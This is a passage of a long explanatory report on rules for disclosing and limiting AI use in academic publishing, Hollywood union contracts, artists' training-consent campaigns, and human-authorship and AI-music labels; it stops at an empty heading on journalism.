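Authors may not disclose AI use because they expect readers to think less of them. He and Bu cite two experimental papers from 2025. Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* reports that disclosing AI use erodes trust, and Reif, Larrick and Soll report a social penalty for using AI at all. Times Higher Education gave the same explanation in its 2026 headline, *Fear of stigma blamed*. He and Bu mention it second, after the possibility that authors don't know the rules or can't tell how much use they have to declare. They tested neither explanation, and how much referees mark down papers for disclosed AI use is still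 an open question.

Even a small penalty for disclosing AI use can give authors a reason to conceal it. Suppose disclosure does harm c to an author's reputation, and concealment does harm s if someone proves it, which happens with probability d. A self-interested author will conceal whenever d × s is less than c. For copy-editing, d is close to zero, because word counts cannot prove that an individual paper used AI and a detector's verdict is hard to defend as proof. Authors also adapt. Saad and Ting found that the excess of marker words in assisted papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026.

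A penalty for disclosure also depends on readers assuming that a paper without an AI statement involved no AI. If half of all papers show traces of AI, that is a poor assumption, and authors who used none have a reason to say so. De Bie asks them to, though he admits that they sometimes need convincing, and only six of his 152 papers included such a statement. If every paper had to carry a statement, an author who wanted to hide AI use would have to lie in writing, which is more serious than leaving something out. Springer told the editorial board De Bie serves on that it would require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026.

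### Kretschmer's case for detailed disclosure

In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences urgently need to require detailed disclosure of AI use. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had long favoured the idea but did not think it pressing until he served on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, which received about 50 per cent more papers than it expected.

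At least 12 of the 42 papers in his pile were poor and relied heavily on AI. He could dismiss half at a glance, but the others took real effort to assess. One received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. SODA's reviewers need not read beyond the first ten pages. Another paper's authors admitted that language models had written all of it and that they had never read it. They were testing whether such a paper could get past referees, and planned to train their paper-writing model on the feedback.

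Kretschmer argues that mathematics has never had to treat research ethics as a central concern, because readers can check a proof without trusting an experimenter. AI removes that protection when it produces convincing papers faster than anyone can referee them. He thinks authors in doubt should report more detail than necessary, and his own essay opens by listing what he used GPT-5.6 Sol for, including recalling words he could define but not remember.

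SODA already required disclosure, which complicates Kretschmer's case for a disclosure rule. He calls SODA's policy vague and full of loopholes, and says that authors who broke it wasted reviewers' time and rarely faced discipline, while only a few honest authors gave enough detail to be useful. A stricter rule would probably help with honest authors, since referees could first check the lemmas that came from a model. It would do much less about people who submit papers they have not read. Kretschmer does not claim that disclosure would solve everything, and his rule seems unlikely to work without penalties that SODA was apparently reluctant to impose.

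### Sanctions

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that 506 ICML reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model had used one anyway, in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed from the reviewer pool the 51 people who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

The heavier penalty was the rejection of papers. Reciprocal reviewers at ICML are authors who review in connection with their own submission. Of the 506 reviewers found to have broken the AI policy, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. The chairs rejected all 497 of those papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, without judging their merit. The rejections applied whether or not co-authors knew what the reviewer had done. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned reviewers that breaking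 the AI policy could lead to the rejection of all their papers.

The organisers had hidden a marker in each submitted file that tended to leave a trace in any review a model wrote from it, and a person checked every flagged review. They estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They did not say how many reviewers appealed, though some wrote to accept responsibility. The chairs conceded that the method was easy to evade and might catch only the most careless cases, so the true number of violations was probably higher.

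The penalty was defensible because each reviewer had chosen Policy A or said that either policy was acceptable. The chairs punished reviewers for breaking a promise, without judging the quality of their reviews or their intentions. A broken promise is easier to establish than whether an author used AI extensively enough to have to disclose it.

arXiv has approached the problem from the other side. Under a rule that CERN Courier (2026) reported in July, authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the year is up, as The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, quotes the rule, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept any further paper before its authors can post it on arXiv.

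Evidence of this type is becoming more common. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. One paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A made-up reference is easy to prove, and authors cannot plausibly say that they had checked it. But arXiv's penalty is for failing to check, so an author who lets a model write the whole paper, corrects its mistakes and doesn't disclose the model's use leaves none of the evidence the rule requires.

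## Contract limits on AI in film and television

American screenwriters also work under a disclosure rule, but it binds the companies that hire them. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), won the rule by striking. The law firm Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* (2023) dates the strike from 2 May to 24 September 2023, when the union reached a deal with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services. AI was one of several issues, along with pay and the health and pension funds. Michigan Public (2023) reported that 99 per cent of the vote was in favour of the deal.

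### What the writers won

In Article 72 of the writers' basic agreement, which sets out the AI terms (WGA, 2023), the companies agree that AI is not a person and so cannot be a "writer". Nothing an AI system writes is therefore "literary material", the agreement's term for the stories and scripts that earn their writers fees, credit and residuals (payments for later showings). Journals also refuse AI authors, usually because a machine cannot take responsibility for a paper. The screenwriters instead wanted to stop a studio from using an AI draft to reduce what it owed a human writer.

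Most of the article covers studios that give a writer unpublished AI text to base a script on. The studio must disclose that AI produced the text. It cannot count the text as assigned material when setting the writer's fee, or as source material for the credits, as it could with a novel. It also cannot use the text to deny the writer separated rights, which let the creator of an original story keep some rights in it after selling the script. In LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, one writer explained that AI text "does not stand on its own" and so cannot take the place of a book that a screenwriter adapts. A studio might have got around these rules by publishing an AI story and then assigning it as if it were a book, so the companies promised not to publish AI text for that purpose.

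A company may not require a writer, as a condition of employment, to use a program that generates script material, though it may require one that checks for plagiarism. Writers can choose to use AI if the company consents and they follow its policies. Either side can therefore keep AI out of a script, and both a writer who uses ChatGPT without the company's consent and a company that requires its use would break the agreement.

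The two sides settled nothing about AI training, but writers and the union kept the right to argue that studios and AI developers need permission to train models on scripts. *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over, and Yes, Studios Can Use AI* reports that the union did not immediately reply when Vice asked whether that put all scripts off limits. The companies also agreed to meet the union at least twice a year, if it asked, to discuss how they were using AI.

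### One AI draft, two writers

The agreement gives the example of a studio that has a chatbot write a feature screenplay and then hires a writer, A, to rewrite it. The studio must pay A at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra sum the agreement sets for a screenplay written without assigned material, as if A had written it from scratch. A counts as the first writer and can still claim separated rights, and the chatbot's draft doesn't affect the credits. If the studio then hires a second writer, B, to revise A's version, B receives the minimum for a rewrite, and the union considers A's script when it decides who gets credit.

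Without the clause, the studio could have treated the chatbot's draft as assigned material and paid A for a rewrite, which has a lower minimum. A would also have received only part of the story credit and had a weak claim to any rights in the story.

In television the difference can decide whether a writer has health insurance. The agreement's other example is an AI-written story that a writer turns into a teleplay, the script of an episode. The studio must pay the minimum for both story and teleplay. According to a summary by the WGA (2026), that minimum was $46,759 for an hour of network prime time, and the union's health plan used the same figure as its annual earnings threshold. One such script qualified its writer for the plan, but a fee for the teleplay alone would not have. From July 2027 the threshold will be 10 per cent above the script minimum. Payment for the teleplay alone would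 also have reduced residuals. The memorandum that the WGA (2026) signed in April sets the base for calculating streaming residuals on a one-hour episode at $30,398 for story and teleplay together but $21,058 for the teleplay, nearly a third less. The 2026 contract closed that gap for writers credited with the teleplay when nobody has a story credit.

A less obvious case arises when A uses AI with the studio's consent. The agreement treats the resulting script as A's literary material and "not material 'produced' by" AI, so that writers don't lose pay or credit for using a tool. But on a literal reading, the studio could then pay B for a rewrite of a script that a chatbot mostly wrote, without telling B. The studio would save no money on A's fee, but B might have turned the job down if told. The WGA's guide for members, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interprets the duty to disclose more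 broadly. It says companies must also disclose material that merely incorporates AI text, though the union would have to persuade an arbitrator of that.

### Digital replicas

Actors can lose work to copies of their own faces and voices. SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen actors and broadcasters, was on strike from July to November 2023, overlapping with the writers' strike. The gains that SAG-AFTRA (2023) listed for its members included informed consent and payment for digital replicas, which are AI copies of a particular performer, living or dead.

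The contract distinguishes two kinds of digital replica. An employment-based replica is made through a job, typically by scanning the performer on set. An independently created replica is made some other way, and may be a copy the performer already owned. In both cases the producer generally needs the performer's consent. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) shows where the 2023 rules had left room for evasion. Producers could now build a replica from a film's ordinary footage without scanning anyone, and the old wording left it unclear whether that replica counted as employment-based. They could alter a performance without asking again if the change stayed within what the performer had "scripted, performed and/or recorded", but nothing stopped them from relying on a script written later. They could also use a replica to dub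 an actor into another language without consent, and the fee for an independently created replica was negotiable, with no minimum.

The 2026 agreement deals with each of these. A replica made from footage now has the same protection as one made from a scan. A script counts as "scripted" only if the performer had received it by the last day they worked on the scene. Performers receive at least the day rate for independently created replicas, and residuals where a live performance would have earned them. Dubbing will require consent on productions that begin filming from July 2027.

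Producers must have a business reason for asking to scan someone, although they don't have to volunteer it. A producer that sells a replica stays liable for how the buyer uses it unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same rules in writing, including arbitration. This matters because the buyer may never have signed the union's contract, and a replica may outlast the company that made it.

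Producers may no longer use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. In 1942 the record companies held out against the musicians' union partly by releasing stockpiled recordings. A studio with replicas of its cast could do the same, and could also generate new performances. Video-game performers, who struck in July 2024 and ratified a new contract a year later, had already won the right to suspend consent to new replica material during a strike. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes the treatment of AI as the most notable change in that contract. The contract distinguishes several forms of AI and sets rules for each.

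### Tilly Norwood

Replica rules protect identifiable people, but Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" made by the London studio Particle6, resembles no particular performer. In July 2026 Particle6 announced that Norwood would lead *Misaligned*, a feature-length comedy-drama about an AI being. Pierrepont (2026), in *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*, reports SAG-AFTRA's response that Norwood is "not an actor" but a computer-generated character trained on professional performers' work without permission or payment. The film had not been released by the end of September, when KYMA's *AI-generated actress on film debut and Hollywood backlash* (2026) carried a television interview with the character.

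If the union is right about the training, Norwood draws on the work of a great many actors, but none of them can object under the replica rules. The 2023 contract gave performers a say when a producer prompts an AI system with their name and features and the resulting face has eyes, ears, a nose or a mouth recognisable as theirs. A face blended from thousands of others has no feature recognisable as any one actor's.

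The contract has a separate category for "synthetic performers", which the 2026 version shortens to "Synthetics". A Synthetic is made with generative AI for a role in which no person has been cast. It must be meant to give, and actually give, the clear impression of being a human performer, without being recognisable as any real performer. A figure voiced by a person does not qualify. Since 2023, producers who want to use a Synthetic have had to notify the union and bargain over it.

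Norwood fits this definition imperfectly. The definition would not apply if a producer hired someone to voice the character. The stricter promises that producers made in 2026 cover Synthetics in "a human role that would otherwise be performed by a human", but publicity for *Misaligned* describes Norwood's character as having "no real body" and "no childhood". Actors have long played robots, so the union could argue that the part would otherwise have gone to a person. However, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, gave a synthetic character as an example of what producers might cite to justify using a Synthetic. SAG-AFTRA aimed its warning about notice and bargaining at producers who have signed the contract. Those requirements would apply to them if they made a film with Norwood, whatever Particle6 does on its own.

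Eline van der Velden, who runs Particle6, maintains in CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs* that Tilly Norwood creates work for creative people without taking any from actors. The union answers, in The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* (2026), that audiences aren't interested in performances "untethered from the human experience". Even if that is true of leading roles, it may be much less true of background roles. Pierrepont thinks producers of low-budget films, advertising and short videos could find it attractive to replace some of their background or supporting cast with AI, eliminating jobs that working actors depend on.

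### A levy or an arbitrator

Before the 2026 talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand what people in the industry called the "Tilly tax". For each synthetic performer, the producer would have paid into a fund the amount a union member would have earned in the role. The musicians' union had won a similar fund in the 1940s, financed by a fee on every record. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* cites two studio sources who said the studios would not consider the idea because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios dislike setting terms for a technology before there is a practice to base them on.

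The union instead accepted a test under which producers state that they do not intend to put a Synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. A producer who wants a Synthetic for a dangerous stunt would have to explain why a replica of a paid, consenting performer would not do. If bargaining fails, the union can go to arbitration, where damages can exceed what an actor would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit into the shooting schedule.

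The agreement leaves "significant additional value" undefined. Crabtree-Ireland sees this as an advantage because a company that can't predict an arbitrator's decision is taking a risk. A levy would still have been a more reliable deterrent, because it would have cancelled the saving on an actor's pay every time, whereas damages do so only if the union brings a case and wins. If a studio puts the union's chance of success at one in four, damages must be four times the actor's pay to have the same effect on its budget, so the scheme depends on the permission to exceed that pay. The first ruling will also reduce the uncertainty, and if the studio wins, others will know roughly what they can do without paying damages.

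### The 2026 renewals

The writers settled first, in April. Their new contract keeps all of Article 72 and adds one requirement. A company that licenses scripts for training a commercial AI system must notify the union and discuss the licence if asked. This applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and the system is open to the public, so a studio that trained its own model on its own scripts would not have to notify the union. SAG-AFTRA obtained a similar clause for performances. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* describes the summary as light on AI and says licensing scripts would be only slightly more onerous.

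WGA members approved the deal by 90.4 per cent of 4,738 votes, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). The majority was smaller than the one that ended the strike. SAG-AFTRA reached its agreement on 2 May after two rounds of talks and without a strike. Screen Daily (2026) put the vote at 91.4 per cent in favour.

Both contracts run for four years instead of the usual three. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the studios proposed the longer term for stability and had to make it worthwhile for members. Four years is a long time to fix rules for AI, given that ChatGPT had been available for less than three and a half years when the writers signed. The writers' terms will stand until May 2030 unless both sides agree to reopen them.

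Critics objected mainly to the uses of AI that the unions had not tried to stop. Welk, in *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*, noted that some actors would see anything short of a ban on synthetic performers as a failure. The World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026), which wants members to organise independently of their leaders, called the two contracts "a coordinated betrayal by union bureaucracies". TheWrap argued that no union could have negotiated an outright ban while studios were experimenting with the technology. SAG-AFTRA's members voted on the whole contract, including pensions, so the result shows little about how many shared either opinion.

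The Directors Guild of America (DGA, 2026) renewed a 2023 commitment that a person must perform its members' work, and added a rule giving directors control over AI-generated footage. These terms come closer to guaranteeing human work than anything in Article 72, but a film needs only one director, so a studio gives up little by agreeing to them.

SAG-AFTRA's members have since ratified four-year contracts for television animation, Ray (2026) reported in October in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*. In November the union reached a tentative deal with Netflix, which has had its own agreement with the union since 2019 (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract*).

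### What the clauses leave open

Article 72 sets what a studio must pay a writer who works on an AI draft, but it does not require the studio to hire a writer. A studio could film a chatbot's screenplay unchanged, with no one to credit or pay, without breaking these clauses. Staffing rules, which the 2026 contract extended to more streaming shows, give some protection in television series. While a show is filming, the company must employ the head writer and at least two others, for up to 20 weeks each. For films, copyright may be the main thing holding studios back. The agreement lets a company reject AI material that could weaken its legal claim to the work, and a studio has the same reason to be wary of a script with no human author.

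The clauses also protect pay for each job but do little to protect the number of jobs. If AI allowed a writer to do the work of two, the studio could commission less work from the second, and a producer who needs fewer actors doesn't have to replace any of them with a Synthetic. The WGA already reports fewer jobs, but it attributes this to the contraction of the industry, and its summary includes no estimate of AI's share. Studios are investing in the technology. *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood* (Bahamonde, 2026) cites a Los Angeles Times investigation that found almost 30 of the 250 vacancies at the main studios in late June were related to AI. By July, studios were signing partnerships with AI start-ups more and more openly, according to The Citizen's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026).

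Much of the cheapest production, such as vertical micro-dramas (very short episodes made for phones), falls outside the standard terms. If a studio in the AMPTP makes a micro-drama today, many of the usual terms don't apply and rates are negotiable. SAG-AFTRA can ask for talks once a studio moves beyond experiments, but if the talks fail, the union can only publish advice for people negotiating on their own. Laws can also cover companies that never signed a union contract. Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'* reports that California now requires this disclosure in advertisements, under a bill that SAG-AFTRA supported. The law does not ban the use of synthetic performers.

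Undetected use is harder to assess. A studio must notify the union and every participating writer of the credits it proposes, so to pass off an AI draft as human work it would have to name someone as the writer, since a script with no named writer would stand out. A writer who secretly uses a chatbot faces no such check. Neither side has much reason to raise the issue, because the writer wants the credit and the studio wants the script, and detectors are no better at proving AI use here than they are for journals.

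There is little sign yet that anyone has tested the clauses. The WGA's guide, updated on 13 November 2026, lists the union's actions on AI since 2023, including court briefs, letters to studio heads and support for several bills, but it lists no grievance or arbitration under Article 72. The guide asks members who come across AI at work to contact the research and public policy department. Studios may be complying, or may rarely give writers an AI draft now that it saves them nothing. Writers may also not have recognised the AI drafts they were given, or the union may have settled disputes privately. On the actors' side, the studios were still calling synthetic performers hypothetical in May, and no arbitrator is known to have ruled on what counts as "significant additional value".

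## Artists' consent to training and labels for human-made work

Most novelists, illustrators and musicians work for themselves, so they have no studio to sign a contract like the screenwriters'. They have campaigned instead for AI developers to ask permission before training on their work, for awards and shops to refuse AI output, and for a label that tells buyers a person made the work. Someone can support one of these demands without the others, though people often treat them as one. A novelist who uses a chatbot for research may still object that its developer trained it on her novels without asking. An award for human writers would have the same reason to reject a model's story even if the developer had paid for all the training data.

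### The Statement on AI Training

Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer, launched the Statement on AI Training in October 2024. The one-sentence statement calls the unlicensed use of creative works to train generative AI "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works", which "must not be permitted". The Art Newspaper (2024) reports that Newton-Rex co-founded Jukedeck, an AI music company that TikTok's owner bought in 2019. He later joined Stability AI, which makes image generators. Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI* reports that he resigned in 2023 because the company used copyrighted work without paying and relied on fair use, an exception in American law that permits some copying without permission.

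The Authors Guild (2024), an American writers' organisation that helped to collect signatures, reported that more than 30,000 people had signed the Statement by 25 October. Publishers Weekly later put the number at nearly 50,000. The signatories include the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, the artist Hans Haacke and all five members of Radiohead. The Guild presents the Statement as a call for regulators to make AI developers buy licences. The signatories ask nothing of one another, unlike the mathematicians who signed the Leiden Declaration.

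A licence is not quite the same as an artist's consent to training, because the copyright owner grants it. The studio normally owns the copyright in a film script, and an illustrator who has sold all rights in a drawing has no say over its licensing. A developer could therefore fully meet the Statement's demand and still train on the work of people it never asked.

Newer campaigns make the same demand. In January 2026, about 800 artists, writers, actors and musicians joined the campaign Stealing Isn't Innovation, as Sato (2026) reported in *Hundreds of creatives warn against an AI slop future*. In March, Newton-Rex organised *Don't Steal This Book*, a protest book of empty pages supported by Ishiguro, Malorie Blackman and many other authors. The campaigners wanted the British government to rule out legalising AI training without permission or payment (Euronews, 2026).

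British authors also want to know which works developers have used, since they can hardly object to a use they don't know about. In a parliamentary petition, *Protect creators' rights*, Edward Phelan asks for a legal duty to disclose this. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice as part of a wider review. After that reply, the petition had 10,463 of the 100,000 signatures needed to be considered for debate.

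BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026), a CNN report from November, describes visual artists leaving both platforms because they fear that AI will take their work and because AI-generated pictures there are already taking their customers. CNN spoke to just over a dozen artists, too few to show how many are leaving. Leaving also gives artists less leverage than the 1942 recording ban gave musicians, because the musicians withheld performances that nobody had yet recorded, whereas an illustrator who closes an account cannot take back pictures that a developer has already copied.

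### Whether learning from published work needs permission

The argument for consent is that a developer copies a book or picture to train a model, which then produces text or images that compete with the maker's own. Other companies that build a product out of somebody's book have to buy the right to do so, and *Don't Steal This Book* calls on AI companies to "pay for books, like everyone else". A fee set by law would satisfy the signatories who want to be paid, but not those who want to control whether their work is used at all.

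AI developers and their defenders reply that learning from published work has never needed permission. A crime writer reads hundreds of crime novels before writing her own, and she owes their authors nothing even if her books later draw readers away from theirs. Copyright covers an author's particular words, but anyone can use the style, technique and facts. If a model has learned only those, its developer seems to owe no more than the crime writer does.

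Supporters of consent answer that the crime writer did not have to copy the novels, and that she or a library bought them. This is the weaker part of their answer, because few authors would be satisfied if a developer bought one copy of every book. The difference in scale is a better argument, since a person takes years to learn to write and then becomes one more competitor, while a model can serve millions of customers at once for very little money. The custom of learning freely developed among people who could each do only a limited amount with what they learned.

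The argument for requiring artists' consent depends on an AI developer both using artists' works and then competing with those artists, and it is fairly strong when both hold. Competition alone does not make a developer's conduct unjust. Photographers took a great deal of business from portrait painters and owed them nothing, but nobody needed the painters' portraits to build a camera.

Even so, a consent rule would protect incomes less than the Statement implies. A model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright pictures would still compete with living illustrators. Because any one picture adds so little to a model, an artist who refuses alone has almost no bargaining power. Artists would gain most if they refused or licensed their work as a group, as the musicians' union did.

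Writing on Techdirt in June 2026, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed A.B. 412, a California bill that would make developers list the copyrighted works they train on. He argued that the US Copyright Office has no list that a computer can search, and that the owner of a picture found online is often impossible to identify. He also thinks the bill would entrench the largest AI companies. That is a real drawback, but owners are hard to identify because developers collect everything first and ask afterwards. A developer who used only licensed work would know who owned it.

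Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have backed a shared signal for websites that want to refuse training, though NetNewsLedger's *Major AI companies back one website signal for rejecting model training* (2026) notes that compliance would be voluntary. Websites that don't use the signal are treated as permitting training. Only whoever runs a website can set it, so an illustrator who posts on Instagram could not set it herself.

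American courts have partly supported AI developers. In June 2025 two federal judges in California held that training on books was fair use in the cases before them. One of them, William Alsup, also ruled that fair use did not cover Anthropic's keeping a library of pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. The other, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta but thought that authors might win with better evidence of harm to their sales. Publishers are still suing. USA Today and newspapers it owns sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Entangled Text's *News publishers expand AI coalition as legal fights* (2026).

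### Awards and shops that refuse AI work

Award organizers and shops can refuse AI output without waiting for a court or a legislature, but they have to decide how much AI is too much. Members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) thought it set the wrong limit in the new rules for its Nebula Awards, published on 19 December 2025. At first, the rules excluded only works written entirely by a language model. Writers who had used one in some other way could stay on the ballot if they disclosed it, and voters would be told how they had used it.

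Members were furious. Jason Sanford wrote that he was reconsidering his membership, and a few minutes after he posted this, SFWA emailed a reversal. *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards (NEW!)*, by SFWA's president (Ristau, 2025), sets out the old and new wording side by side. Works written even partly by a model were now ineligible, and nominees who had used one "at any point during the writing process" had to disclose it and would be disqualified. The board apologised on 22 December, and SFWA asked members to report the AI use they were seeing in creative writing.

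The revised rule gives writers much less reason to be honest about using AI. Under the first version, a nominee who disclosed it might have lost some votes. Now disclosure means disqualification, and nobody routinely checks nominees who keep quiet. Jane Friedman, who reports on the book trade, does not consider the rule a real policy unless SFWA enforces it with outside AI detectors. The wording is also very broad. Bernoff, in *Moral panic over AI at the Nebula Awards*, points out that AI is now part of Google Search, Microsoft Word and Grammarly, so a literal reading might disqualify a novelist for looking something up. Still, an award can reasonably be stricter than a journal or a publisher, because it is meant to honour writers' skill and readers can still buy a book that it excludes.

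Bandcamp, an online shop where musicians sell directly to fans, banned AI music in January 2026. The ban is a company policy, not a position musicians adopted collectively, though Bandcamp gave musicians' interests as its reason. In its statement, reproduced by FlowingData (2026), Bandcamp describes musicians as "more than mere producers of sound". The ban covers music made entirely with generative AI or relying heavily on it. Bandcamp asks users to report suspicious tracks and, according to Blunt Magazine, reserves the right to remove music on suspicion alone.

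The law firm CMS doubts that this will work well, because listeners are poor judges. In a survey for the streaming service Deezer, 97 per cent of people could not tell AI songs from a human-made one in a blind test. CMS adds that musicians have long used automated tools to correct pitch or isolate a voice, which makes "heavy reliance" hard to define. Side-Line's *Bandcamp bans AI music uploads with new generative AI policy* quotes a musician who had declared his albums AI-generated and thought Bandcamp should have required labels instead of removing them without notice. His complaint about the lack of notice seems fair, but a label would not have satisfied musicians who object to sharing a shop with AI music.

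### What counts as "Human Authored"

The Authors Guild runs the best-developed label for human-made work. It began certifying its members' books in January 2025 and in March 2026 opened the scheme to anyone with a book published in the United States. Under its *Human Authored FAQ*, a book qualifies if people wrote the text, apart from a very small amount that AI generated or modified. Only the body of the book counts, so an AI-made index is allowed.

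The Guild treats any correction from an AI spelling or grammar checker as trifling. It is less clear about an author who has a model edit the whole manuscript. In that case, it suggests asking whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim to be a co-author. Editors often rework sentences on every page without gaining that claim, so a heavily edited book might pass this test and still fail the definition, which allows only a trifling amount of AI-modified text. The Guild's lawyers do not review whole manuscripts for AI use, and they refer authors in doubt to a copyright lawyer.

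Research help, brainstorming and outlining are also allowed. A chatbot could supply the period detail, choose the murderer and plan every chapter, and the novel would still qualify if the author wrote the sentences. The Guild therefore certifies the wording but not the source of the ideas. De Bie's advice to mathematicians is nearly the opposite. He is relaxed about language editing but wants to know which lemmas a model worked on. Both approaches seem right for their own field, because clumsy prose can ruin a novel but does little harm to a proof.

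The Guild treats a translation as a separate work that needs its own certificate. If an author writes a novel in Polish and a model translates it into English, the Polish text qualifies and the English text does not. Anyone who uses the mark on the English edition must make clear which text it covers. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions* similarly lets translators certify only their translation. A translator who polishes a machine's draft would probably not qualify, because the text began as AI output.

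The author might instead have a model translate her Polish draft into English, revise the translation and publish only that. Every character and scene would be hers, but on a plain reading of the rule she could not use the label, while the writer whose chatbot planned the whole plot could. The rule is hardest on people writing in a second language, who seem to rely most on AI help, judging by the biomedical papers.

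### A promise from the author

Authors who register a book with the Guild prove their identity, sign a licence agreement promising that the book is Human Authored, and receive a number that anyone can look up in a public database. The Guild does not examine the book for signs of AI, but an author who lies is in breach of contract and may also be liable for trademark infringement and consumer fraud. Non-members pay $10 a title, and authors need permission to register more than ten titles a year, which should deter people who mass-produce AI books.

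Friedman's main objection is that certification without independent checks means little. She worries less about scammers than about ordinary authors who hide their AI use or think it doesn't count. After talking to small presses that run manuscripts through the detector Pangram, she guesses that between a quarter and a half of non-fiction books contain some AI text. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes a cover artist who swore that no AI was involved and turned out to be lying.

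Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied on Friedman's site that most authors are honest and few would risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a sticker. Publishers already rely on an author's signed promise that a book is original. The comparison is reasonable, but readers can discover plagiarism by finding the earlier book, and AI text has no original to find. The threat of damages therefore deters misuse of the sticker about as weakly as journals' penalties deter undisclosed copy-editing.

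At present authors also have little to gain by lying. Friedman knows of no study showing that certified books sell better, and she doubts that the label has much market value. This also makes the scheme less appealing to honest authors. If readers began to pay more for certified books, false certificates would become profitable and the Guild would need better checks. It has said that it may adopt a detector once it finds a reliable one. Verify My Writing, a commercial rival, already uses Pangram and offers a seal to texts that score 95 or more out of 100.

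A detector would also make mistakes. The Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) reports that publishers have already cancelled several books over suspected AI text, and that many authors fear a false accusation. John Degen, who helped set up the Canadian scheme, rejects any demand for proof. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), from his newsletter The Book (and Bird) Room, he calls the label a promise to the reader. He also thinks that people who run prize-winning books through detectors have aimed much of their effort at new authors of colour. However, a promise helps only readers who have some reason to trust the author.

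Use of these labels is growing from a small base. Members had certified thousands of books by March 2026, according to the Authors Guild. The Society of Authors in Britain started its own version that month. Dillon (2026), in *Human Authored*, counted more than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books by September. The Writers' Union of Canada, which has almost 3,000 members, followed in late November and had nearly a hundred registrations by the next morning.

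### Deezer's labels for AI music

Deezer labels AI music instead of human music. Since June 2025 it has tagged albums in which its software detects fully AI-generated tracks, rather than relying on uploaders to disclose them. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the company's announcement in October, reports nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of everything Deezer receives on peak days. Deezer already keeps them out of its recommendations, and before the end of 2026 it plans to let users remove them from search results as well. Uploaders' own disclosures would be unreliable, since Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of the streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent.

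AI detection works better on music than on prose because music generators leave regular traces in the frequencies of the sound. Deezer claims an accuracy of 99.8 per cent, Music Business Worldwide reports, and Deezer's *Detect AI music* gives a false-positive rate below 0.01 per cent. According to the same page, Deezer receives more than 150,000 tracks a day, of which up to 39 per cent are AI-generated. That leaves roughly 90,000 human tracks, so at that rate Deezer could wrongly label up to nine a day, or about 3,300 a year, as AI and drop them from its recommendations. The error rate is low, but the errors are serious for the musicians affected.

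The rate may be higher for altered recordings. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) found that detectors struggle significantly with edited versions of human songs. People can also edit AI tracks to evade detectors. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors at Deezer, reports that existing detectors are almost perfect on untouched AI tracks but that their performance collapses when someone changes the speed or pitch. The team designed a detector to withstand such changes. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) found that music made jointly by people and AI can also substantially affect detectors' performance.

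Neither label covers work made jointly by people and AI. Deezer tags only fully AI-generated music, and the Guild certifies only books with almost no AI text, so a half-AI song and a half-AI book both reach the public unmarked. Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). Publishers then know whether a book was made with AI, but bookshop customers still have no way to tell.

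## Human editorial control in journalism

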